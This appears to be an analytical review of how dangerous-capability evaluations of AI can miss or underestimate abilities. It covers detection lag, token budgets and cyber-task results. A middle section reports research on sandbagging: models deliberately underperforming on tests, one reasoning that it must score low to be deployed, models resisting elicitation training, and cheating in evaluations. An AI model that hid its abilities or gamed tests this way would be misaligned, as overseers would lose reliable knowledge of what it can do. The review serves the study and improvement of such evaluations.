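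The argument shows that a warning can fail, but it doesn't estimate how often. AISI's cyber results give some support to the worry about the gap. Models succeeded at short tasks before long ones, which was a precursor of sorts, but they succeeded at the longest tasks more than a year earlier than the institute's trends implied.

### A mathematical model of late detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, express the problem of delay as an equation. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity, y. Nobody can directly observe y_t, the true level that AI systems have reached at time t. Evaluators know only the highest level at which one of their tests has detected an ability.

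The quality of the tests enters through a function r(y), the test sensitivity, which is the rate at which evaluators detect an ability at level y if a system has it. The probability that they detect nothing above some level y is then

F(y) = exp(-∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y to y_t

If the sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes

F(y) = e^(-k(y_t - y))

Now let y be a danger threshold. When a system reaches it, y_t equals y and F, the probability that evaluators have missed the crossing, is 1. F falls only as systems move further past the threshold, so detection always lags behind the true danger. Once systems are high on the scale, the evaluators' estimate is too low by about 1/k on average.

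Bova and colleagues illustrate this with danger that rises by one level per time step on a scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. They compare tests of high and low sensitivity, which seem, from their results, to have rates of about 2 and 0.5. They then repeat the comparison with a sensitivity that drops to 0.1 above level 6, as it might if evaluators ran out of money for harder tests.

| Tests | Average lag, if evaluators detect the crossing | Chance that they never detect it |
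|---|---|---|
| High sensitivity throughout | 0.5 steps | under 0.01% |
| Low sensitivity throughout | 1.5 steps | just under 10% |
| High up to level 6, then 0.1 | just under 0.5 steps | about 10% |
| Low up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | about 40% |

The bottom row has a shorter average lag than the second, although its tests are worse. The average includes only the crossings that evaluators detect, and with so few tests above level 6, they detect most crossings early or not at all. An organisation that judged its tests by how quickly past alarms came would therefore overrate them.

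The threshold's position also matters. When Bova and colleagues moved it beyond the point where testing drops off, the chance of missing the crossing rose above 80% even for the evaluators with better tests. Concentrating on severe dangers and neglecting milder ones delayed detection by about one level and left evaluators with little idea that systems were approaching the threshold.

In another simulation, developers invest heavily in tests at first, then cut back as competition increases. The early tests track the danger well for some time, but AI systems eventually advance beyond what the tests can measure, and the estimate of the danger suddenly becomes far too low just past the threshold. The good early record would make this worse if it led people to think they understood the danger. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests close to what current systems can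 do and tests of more severe dangers.

By the same formula, the protection a safety margin gives depends on how sensitive the tests are. With an alert at level 5 and serious danger at level 7, the probability that the alert comes in time is 1 - e^(-2k), which is 98% at the high sensitivity and 63% at the low one.

### Which assumptions drive the result

Bova and colleagues put every danger on one scale, which assumes that systems develop milder dangers before severe ones. Their equation therefore describes weak or missing tests much better than it describes a dangerous ability with no precursor.

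They also assume no false positives, so the estimate can never be higher than the true level. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations, so real estimates can be too high as well as too low.

The most important assumption is that a system that fails one test is no more or less likely to fail another. This makes the probability of a miss fall quickly as evaluators add tests. But tests often share a scaffold, a token budget or a team with the same blind spots. Suppose there is a 10% chance that one such fault makes a system fail every test. The chance of missing the danger is then at least 10%, however many tests evaluators add, while the formula would put it at under 0.01% for the high-sensitivity tests.

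Bova and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, and they could not work out sensitivities for real evaluations. Their numbers are illustrative, so a planner could not use them to set a margin. Their finding that detection lags behind danger, especially where tests are sparse, is more robust because it depends much less on the exact formula.

### Models that hide what they can do

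Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, could also make a system fail every test at once. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe several ways it could arise in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A dishonest developer could train a model to do badly on safety tests. A developer might try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only suppress it. Or a capable model might underperform strategically to avoid being restricted or retrained.

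Researchers have shown that models can underperform when their instructions give them a reason to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such research, recounts an early experiment in which researchers ordered a model to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information. In another, they gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it had without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

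Stronger models may be better at deliberately scoring low. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first answered MMLU's multiple-choice questions normally and were then asked to aim for a lower score. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more susceptible to this request. That is unsurprising, since following an instruction to aim for a particular score takes some skill.

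Whether models underperform on a test also depends on the kind of task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that cues about the consequences of a test could lead models to underperform even though nobody had trained them to deceive. On programming tasks, however, models wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform but then produced correct code.

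An evaluator who sees a low score must decide whether the model cannot do the task or is deliberately underperforming, usually without knowing its true ability. Doctors face a similar problem when they suspect a patient of faking memory loss. One of their methods is to ask multiple-choice questions. Someone who knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing, so a patient who gets almost none right must know the answers and be avoiding them.

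*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour a particular answer position instead of avoiding the correct answer, so the method would not reliably expose them. A model that imitates ignorance well enough will score at chance, as would a model that doesn't know the answers.

Another approach, which *Propensities Please* (2026) uses, is to compare a model's scores on harmless tasks with and without a note saying that the task belongs to a dangerous-capability evaluation. A lower score with the note suggests that the model is holding back. But these models also had instructions to underperform covertly on such evaluations, so the experiment tests detection and provides little evidence of how often models would underperform without being told to.

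### Attempts to recover a hidden ability

To test whether elicitation can defeat sandbagging, researchers need a model whose true ability they know. They can create one by training a model to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. They measure what the model can do with the password, then try to get the same performance without it.

Hofstätter and colleagues ran such an experiment in 2025. They used ordinary password-locked models and others trained with circuit-breaking, a technique that suppressed the ability more firmly. Their elicitation methods included giving the model a few worked examples in the prompt, starting its answer for it, altering its internal signals as it ran (activation steering), and fine-tuning it.

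On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, and combinations of methods did better still. Activation steering did not work. When the researchers had suppressed a model's programming ability by circuit-breaking, only further training recovered it, either by showing the model demonstrations or by teaching it not to refuse. An outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a model might therefore find hidden hazardous knowledge but miss a hidden ability to program. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have enough access.

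Taylor and colleagues made the problem harder by staging a contest between two small teams. The red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests, and the blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tests. The red team also gave the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Reading transcripts and changing prompts did not help much, because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Probes, which look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better, but the harmless oddities caused false alarms.

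In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct demonstrations. Training on a single demonstration from the test in question restored every sandbagger's full performance. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because this training also improved some models that weren't sandbagging. Training the models not to refuse had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues but failed here, as did training on demonstrations from other tests.

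This result is better for an early-warning test than the score of two out of five suggests. To find out what a model can do, an evaluator does not have to prove that it was hiding anything. They can train a copy of every model on a correct demonstration and use the higher score. If an honest model also improves, that is useful to know, because an attacker with the model's files could give it the same training.

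But the method needs somebody who can supply a correct demonstration. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can do this for an ability no human has, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has discovered. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. They used a single base model for both sandbaggers and tested only tasks with clear right answers. In *Exploration Hacking* (2026), Jang, Falck and colleagues found that specially prepared models could resist one kind of training meant to elicit an ability, although another kind quickly recovered it.

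### Whether models underperform unprompted

All of these recovery experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but found no evidence yet that they attempted it spontaneously.

*Below-Chance Blindness* cites 2024 work by Meinke and colleagues as showing that some models scheme spontaneously, including by underperforming, but Taylor and colleagues describe the same work as evidence from crafted scenarios. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a prompt. In the mathematics experiment, nobody told the model to do badly, but the researchers gave it a goal and a reason why a high score would defeat that goal. Outside an experiment, a model could come across such a reason in its training data or in a company's documents.

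In the more recent *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested a related question, whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI laboratory. They confirmed no cases of sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work, but they did so openly. Open refusals also lower a score, but anyone who reads the logs can see them.

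Developers also search their own test records. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2 Frontier Alignment*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation, the company had a model check a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging and refusals. Anthropic thinks a model is unlikely to sandbag without ever mentioning it in its written reasoning. The commentary says this will probably stop being true just when the danger becomes serious.

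On this evidence, sandbagging is probably not a common reason for low scores today. Small budgets and poor scaffolds are much better documented causes. But tests for deliberate concealment can miss it, so these findings are weaker evidence about more capable models that may hide their abilities better.

### Why an unreliable alarm can still help

Defenders of evaluations can reply that few useful alarms are guaranteed to work. People install smoke detectors even though some fires start where there is no detector. If tests catch even half of the dangerous models in time, developers can prevent harm that would otherwise have occurred.

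Barnett and Thiergart largely agree, but they worry about how people will respond when tests find no danger. Suppose that tests would prevent 60% of the expected harm, and that general precautions, such as strong security and restricted access, would prevent 70%. If the two work independently, using both would leave only 12% of the harm. But if clean test results persuade a developer to drop the precautions, 40% remains, which is more than the 30% that would remain if the developer had kept the precautions and never tested.

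An imperfect evaluation is worth having if people treat the absence of a warning as only weak evidence of safety. This is difficult for companies under commercial pressure, because one of the main things they want from a test is permission to relax expensive precautions.

### Stating the assumptions openly

Another reply is that developers can write down the assumptions behind a warning system so that others can check them. Barnett and Thiergart propose this themselves in *Declare and Justify*, where they list seven assumptions behind forecasts from precursors:

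1. The developer has considered all the ways in which the next models could cause harm.
2. The test tasks are a good measure of the precursor abilities.
3. A model cannot gain the dangerous ability without the precursors.
4. Evaluators have elicited the precursors adequately.
5. The gap is large enough for evaluators to notice the precursors in time.
6. The developer is tracking everything that improves its models, including data and algorithms as well as compute.
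7. Evaluators can turn all this into accurate forecasts.

Developers would publish their reasons for believing each of these assumptions, except where publication would help attackers, and independent experts would review the reasons. Some of the assumptions seem checkable. A reviewer can ask the company's engineers what has improved its models, or look at whether past models acquired a supposed precursor before the more serious ability. Forecasters can publish dated predictions and let others score them.

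This reply is reasonable but incomplete, because checking an assumption may show that nobody can justify it. Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can currently justify the third and fifth assumptions, and they suggest that regulators could halt development when justifications are inadequate. Applied strictly, their rule might stop the training of all leading models now. A government unwilling to do that could still require publication, which would at least show how much of a company's confidence comes from its test results and how much from assumptions about the next model.

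Past models also provide a limited check. Only a few generations of models may precede a dangerous one, and a sequence that has held for five generations can break when a developer changes its training method.

### What a demonstrated success can do without a forecast

The sceptical argument is weakest against demonstrations of an ability that already exists. When the CRUX team's agent published an app, the team didn't need a theory of precursors to justify telling Apple. Legislators who doubt a forecast may also find a working attack harder to dismiss. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluations can give governments shared reference points and help build support for safety requirements or restrictions on development.

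Demonstrating a dangerous ability in an evaluation gives warning before the ability becomes cheap or common, but not before it exists. That may be enough for an app store preparing for spam. It would come too late if the first system with the ability could do irreversible harm by itself. Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken", which fairly describes what a successful demonstration proves.

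None of the replies gives evaluators a way to prove that a model lacks an ability, or to rule out a dangerous ability that appears without a precursor. However, the gradual progress on cyber tasks suggests that most abilities do not appear that way. The sceptics' broader claim, that evaluations cannot reliably forecast future abilities, is right about dates and particular abilities but less convincing about the general direction of progress, which trends have often predicted correctly.

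Barnett and Thiergart's practical advice follows from the claims that hold up. They want developers to set much more conservative limits than they would if tests were reliable, and to give outside auditors the same access as their own staff, including the ability to fine-tune models. They also want much heavier investment in security. A developer that waits for an alert before protecting its model's files risks having them stolen first.

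## How much ordinary test budgets hide

A low score caused by a small token budget is easier to investigate than one caused by sandbagging, because an evaluator can raise the budget and see whether the score changes. If it hardly changes, ordinary benchmarks already show most of what a model can do, and there is less need for expensive best-case tests. If it rises a lot, warnings based on ordinary benchmark trends and thresholds will come late.

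### How a model uses a larger budget

With more tokens, a model can make one long attempt, in which it reads error messages, abandons approaches that fail and checks its work. Long attempts fill the model's context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces earlier text with a summary the model writes. McFadyen and colleagues did this whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model can then keep working for millions of tokens, though the summary may omit something the model needs later.

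An evaluator can instead split the same budget among several independent, parallel attempts. This helps when a model sometimes starts with the wrong approach. But on a task with many steps, ten attempts with a tenth of the budget each may all run out before finishing.

Evaluators can also let a model submit an answer, keep working and submit another. Some tell the model whether each answer was correct, while others leave it to judge for itself.

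The best method depends partly on the size of the budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several methods on 15 hard programming tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, generating several independent answers solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model tested and revised its code solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, independent answers solved 78% and the loop solved 93%. Each task accounts for almost seven percentage points, so small differences mean little, but this reversal is large.

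Very long attempts eventually lose this advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) tested four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated their solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. Making ten times as many independent attempts as a rival gives ten-to-one odds of having the best solution, so independent attempts gain 400 points with every tenfold increase in tokens. The agents' solutions kept improving up to 100 million tokens, but continuing a single run eventually gained less than spending the same tokens on independent attempts would have.

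Several agents can also divide the work. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026) found that teams under a lead agent did better than agents working alone but cost substantially more.

### The March 2026 study of cyber tasks

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports tests that the institute ran with Irregular, an AI security company. Each organisation ran some of its private cyber tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both used a form of compaction.

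Recent models benefited from token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models also benefited, but less. The old and new models used the same type of scaffold, so the difference probably came from the models, although AISI could not measure the effects of model and scaffold separately. AISI also cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate the success rates precisely.

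Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

S(B) = S(B0) + g × log2(B/B0)

Here S(B) is the success rate with budget B, B0 is a smaller starting budget, and g is the gain per doubling. AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times between those two points, so the gain is about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%.

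AISI's attempts cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. Irregular paid less than $1 per attempt on easier tasks, up to $20 on most others and close to $100 on a few of the hardest. At $10 each, the 355 attempts behind one model's capture-the-flag score would cost about $3,550. A government institute can afford that, so token prices alone do not justify a limit of one or two million tokens for tasks like these.

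### What a success costs

Irregular proposes choosing a budget using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. With a very small budget, almost no attempt succeeds, so each success is expensive. As the budget grows, the cost per success falls, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The curves AISI and Irregular measured on difficult tasks had this shape.

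The table gives an invented example. It assumes that a million tokens cost $0.20, that failed attempts use their whole budget, and that successful ones stop early.

| Token limit | Successes in 100 attempts | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 10 million | 12 | $188 | $16 |
| 50 million | 20 | $852 | $43 |

AISI suggests that evaluators can find a good budget near the minimum of this curve, which is 10 million tokens in the example. That budget is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it may stop the test too soon for an early warning. The last eight successes cost an extra $664, or $83 each, a price many attackers would pay for a break-in.

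Whether those late successes matter depends on which tasks they came from. If all 100 attempts were at the same task, an attacker would do better to start again after 10 million tokens than to continue. But if the attempts covered many tasks, the late successes may have come from tasks that no short attempt ever solves. AISI's 8% were tasks of this kind, at least in the attempts it made. An evaluator therefore needs to plot success rate against tokens used for each important task, as well as for the whole set.

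### Seven benchmarks under one procedure

The March study could not show whether larger budgets matter outside cybersecurity. In June, McFadyen and colleagues published a comparison across seven benchmarks. They tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. For the other two, they used earlier AISI results for ten models on the capture-the-flag tasks and five models on the simulated network attack, which brought the total to 12 models.

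On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold and attempted each task five times under each of two conditions. In one condition, the model learned only that its answer had been saved, and it could keep working. In the other, it learned whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and a fully correct answer ended the attempt. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the attempt ended early if another model judged three or more answers in a row to be equivalent. In the cyber tests, models always learned whether they had succeeded.

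The result for each model is a curve instead of a single score. For tasks with a pass-or-fail result, its height at t tokens is

S(t) = attempts solved within t tokens / all attempts

To compare these curves with ordinary practice, the researchers looked at the limits in 61 published sources, 42 of which gave no token limit. For the two software benchmarks, they estimated how many tokens their own models had used when the usual time or turn limit would have stopped them.

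The table shows the average gain over the usual budget, with both conditions combined. Where published budgets vary, the largest is the baseline. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, calculated by dividing each gain by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Budget tested | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
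|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The small gain on TerminalBench is misleading because the budget grew by only slightly more than a third. The estimated gain per tenfold increase in budget is nearly as large as on FrontierMath, though this estimate is rough because it is projected from such a small increase.

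The size of the original budget matters just as much. Published Terminal-Bench tests set a different time limit for each task, and the researchers' lowest estimate of the equivalent budget is about 930,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up from mid-2026, reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The smallest published budgets for software therefore hide a good deal, although the largest hide little on SWE-Bench Pro. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) supports this conclusion with a rerun of Terminal-Bench that gave agents up to 32 times the original time limit. It found that most of the difference between scaffolds came from the time limit, which penalised the slower ones.

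The FrontierMath result is uncertain because the researchers used only 12 problems, and solving one more adds over eight points to a model's score. The gain also varied between models, with a spread of 11 points around the average. Newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

### Where the curves levelled off

McFadyen and colleagues treated a curve as levelling off if, at the end of the tested range, it was rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. This standard is strict, so a curve can count as still rising even when a realistic increase in budget would hardly change the score.

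All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On the simulated network attack, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, made little progress at any budget. Claude Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the steps.

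On FrontierMath, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model levelled off within the usual 64,000 tokens, but without feedback five of the six did before 5 million. On HealthBench, all six levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

AISI claims that newer models gain more from extra computing. This is well supported for capture the flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where later models gained more from each tenfold increase once they had begun to solve tasks. The relationship was weak or absent on the other three benchmarks with enough tasks to check. Newer models did well mainly because they solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently, and less because they used fewer tokens. But AISI reports that they did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

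### Running out of tokens or running out of ideas

A curve can level off for reasons unrelated to the token limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, only 0.3% of attempts with feedback used up their token budget. About 69% ended with a correct answer, and 31% ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong one. Raising the limit further would not have helped that 31% unless something had made the model try a new approach.

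Restarting a task can reveal successes that one long attempt misses. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten attempts that shared the same total budget, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Using ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, where they treated any score above the median as a success. The gains were only three percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and six on TerminalBench, where an attempt needs many steps to make progress.

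On HealthBench, working longer on one answer hardly helped the models, but they could often produce a better answer by starting over. The flat curve therefore doesn't show that they had reached the limit of their ability.

*What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) offers further evidence that some failures persist even when agents have more tokens. It tested agents that improve other models through further training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, about 90% of the improvement came in the first half of the token budget. On AIME 2025, a much harder math competition, about 14 million additional tokens led to only one more solved problem, which could have been chance. The agents had used the extra tokens to refine their first strategy when they needed a different one. The agents in the second CRUX experiment had a similar weakness.

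### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks usually need more tokens. AISI compared the time that people need for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent had used to solve it. The comparison covered 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's cyber tasks, and the relationship was roughly

tokens needed = a × h^b

Here h is the task's length in human time, a is a constant, and b is between about 0.7 and 1.0. A 20-hour task therefore needs 8 to 20 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Because AISI used the successful attempt with the fewest tokens for each task, the pattern probably reflects the work the tasks require and not just wasteful attempts.

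As a rough guide, AISI says that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. The figure for a week looks high, because under the formula a 40-hour task needs at most 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend. But some tasks do need very large budgets. No model completed the simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. On MirrorCode, an Epoch benchmark in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks.

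Suppose that a one-hour task needs one million tokens and that b is 1, so the tokens needed grow in proportion to task length. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, every task longer than two and a half hours fails, however capable the model is. A model that could do five-hour tasks and one that could do 20-hour tasks would get the same score, because the tasks that would distinguish them all exceed the limit.

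### What a larger budget does to time horizons

In its follow-up, AISI estimates that raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the 80% time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one recent model, the same change raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

The budget was not the only limit on the models. By the formula above, 20 times as many tokens should be enough for tasks 20 to about 70 times as long, but the estimated horizon grew only sevenfold. Presumably the models could not do some of the longer tasks at any budget. The test could also have missed part of the increase, because it had so few long tasks.

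That shortage makes the 14-hour figure uncertain. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the estimate is an extrapolation. In May, AISI kept the 2.5-million-token limit because it could not calculate horizons without the limit, but for the follow-up it used a fitting method that penalises extreme curves. Such a method can produce a finite estimate even when a model almost never fails, but the estimate then depends partly on the penalty.

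The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with some of the earlier results. With 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 had solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the token limit. Failures on shorter tasks or the new fitting method may explain the low estimate. The evidence that a larger budget lengthens the horizon is therefore stronger than the evidence for either number.

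The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. For models released over the past year, AISI found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Both are shorter than AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months, which covered a longer period and did not include the newest models.

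A larger token budget makes the trend steeper because it raises newer models' scores more than older models'. An older model that has stopped making progress after a million tokens gains little from another 49 million, while a newer one may still be making progress when it reaches the limit.

A test with 2.5 million tokens could show a 14-hour horizon roughly six to eight months later than a test with 50 million, because going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings at 67 to 91 days each. That is longer than many companies would need to build safeguards. The delay would be shorter if the true horizon at the larger budget is below 14 hours.

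### Whether feedback reflects real use

Much of this evidence comes from evaluations that give models feedback on whether their answers are correct. Some tasks provide this feedback anyway. An agent in a capture-the-flag task can see whether it has found the flag, and a coding agent can run tests. McFadyen and colleagues consider correctness feedback most realistic where such checks exist and less realistic for open-ended expert questions.

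Feedback made the greatest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, although nobody would have an answer key to such questions in real life. Allowing repeated answers raised success by 25 points with feedback and by 9 without it. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model with feedback could try each option until it found the right one. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether models eventually succeeded.

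Even without feedback, the scoring was generous, because an attempt counted as solved if any of its answers was correct. A user who received a dozen different answers might not know which to trust. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. They didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot suggested that another model could often choose the right answer on some benchmarks, which would recover much of the loss.

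For cyberattacks, the feedback is realistic but the unlimited retries may not be. The networks in AISI's tests have no active defenders, so a model can fail any number of times without consequences. On a defended network, someone might notice a failed attempt and block the intruder. Attackers can avoid some of this risk by practising on their own copy of the target software, where a failed attempt only uses up tokens. The high-budget results are therefore better evidence of how well a model can find flaws in widely available software than of how well it can move unnoticed through a hospital's network.

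### What a curve offers each side

Supporters of aggregate measures can reasonably say that the remedy for a restrictive budget is a better benchmark. A curve of average scores across budgets keeps the advantages of an average and lets evaluators compare models at any budget. A single demonstration would not have shown that AISI's trend gets steeper as the budget grows.

The high-budget end of the curve also gives supporters of best-case testing part of what they want, because it shows what someone with more money could achieve. Since prices tend to fall, an attempt that costs $60 this year may soon cost a few dollars. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no technical sophistication to get this gain.

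But the curve covers only one kind of elicitation. McFadyen and colleagues used the same simple scaffold throughout, and describe their results as a conservative lower bound. They did not fine-tune the models, design a scaffold for each benchmark or help an agent past a broken web page. When the curve levels off, more tokens no longer help with that scaffold, but scores might rise again with a different one.

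A curve of success rate against token budget can exaggerate how much a small budget lowers performance. Evaluators usually build the whole curve from long attempts, by counting how many had succeeded at each earlier point. A model told that it had only a million tokens might work more directly and submit an answer sooner. Evaluators could measure this error by running some attempts with a real limit of a million tokens.

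Developers who rely on preset triggers need to specify the test budget as well as the score. In AISI's hypothetical example, an alert with a 20% threshold would trigger at a budget of 50 million tokens but not at 2 million. If the rule doesn't specify a budget, a company could avoid an alert by testing with a smaller one. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves additional tasks as its budget grows. A trigger could require a budget at least that large and treat a score that is still rising with budget as grounds for further testing.

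The main difficulty is cost, since some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a program that stops running a test once the estimated score is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. Those benchmarks included MATH and GPQA Diamond, which consist of self-contained questions, so the savings on long agent tasks may be smaller. Evaluators could still use the savings from easy tasks to run longer attempts at hard ones.

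### What would settle the question in other fields

AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, which would explain the strong results in cybersecurity, programming and mathematics. A few studies from other fields fit this explanation. In one of them, *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), agents arranged the parts of analog computer chips and could check their designs as they worked. OpenAI's models put more effort into larger designs, and their scores fell less as the designs grew. But using more tokens did not always lead to higher scores. GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34 million.

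*AutoDataBench* (2026) tested agents that write training tasks for other models. Kimi K3's score rose from 0.18 to 0.54 when the time limit increased from 45 minutes to three hours. The agent used the extra time to run its draft tasks on the other model and adjust their difficulty, which it couldn't have judged by reasoning alone.

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) found that agents can also reproduce the results of published social-science papers. The better of their systems led because it used many more tokens. However, most errors arose because the papers did not fully describe their methods. An agent with a larger budget could try more guesses at a missing detail, but it might have no way to tell which was right.

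Using more tokens does not always help in security work either. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 got the best score on a defensive benchmark with about a tenth of the tokens that DeepSeek's models used. This comparison doesn't show whether Opus 4.8 would have done even better with more tokens, because the models differ in ability as well as in token use. The paper recommends comparing a model with itself, by checking what a completed attempt had already achieved at a lower token budget.

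An experiment on that principle could measure the gap in a field without automatic checks, such as medical diagnosis, legal advice or planning laboratory work. The evaluators would give several leading models a few hundred unpublished problems and budgets up to 100 times the usual one. The models would get no feedback on correctness, and each would choose one answer on reaching the usual budget and another at the end. Experts would grade both answers without knowing which was which. In some attempts, the model should work through the problem in several parallel runs and then choose the final answer, because HealthBench results show that starting again can raise scores substantially even when extending a single attempt barely does.

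With 100 problems, if 15 answers improved and five got worse, the net gain of ten points would have a margin of error of almost nine points either way. With 400 problems and the same proportions, the margin would be about four points. A gain of ten points or more in such a test would mean that ordinary budgets hide substantial capability even where agents cannot check their work. A gain near zero would be convincing only if it held with more than one scaffold and for the newest models, because on FrontierMath the older models levelled off early while their successors kept improving.

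## How long a first success precedes routine success

Testing with a larger token budget reveals successes that a smaller budget would miss, but those successes may still be rare and expensive. They are useful as a warning only if the same result later becomes routine, meaning that an ordinary user can get it on most attempts at a modest price. The sooner that happens, the less time a developer or a hospital has to prepare.

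### Why small gains per step make a rare success common

Long tasks often fail because one step among many goes wrong. If a task has n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. The table shows this probability for a 32-step task, along with the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds.

| Success rate per step | Whole task | At least one of ten attempts |
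|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 3% | 29% |
| 95% | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| 99.7% | 91% | over 99.9% |

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time fails a task of about 30 steps in four attempts out of five, but someone who can make ten attempts will probably succeed at least once. If the model's success rate per step rises to 98%, it completes the task about half the time.

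If developers halve the failure rate per step every six months, a model that starts out succeeding at 95% of steps would complete the whole task half the time after about eight months and 91% of the time after about two years. A first success would therefore leave little time for a network's defenders, who have to worry well before an attack is reliable, while a company that wants to leave the work to an unsupervised agent would have to wait much longer.

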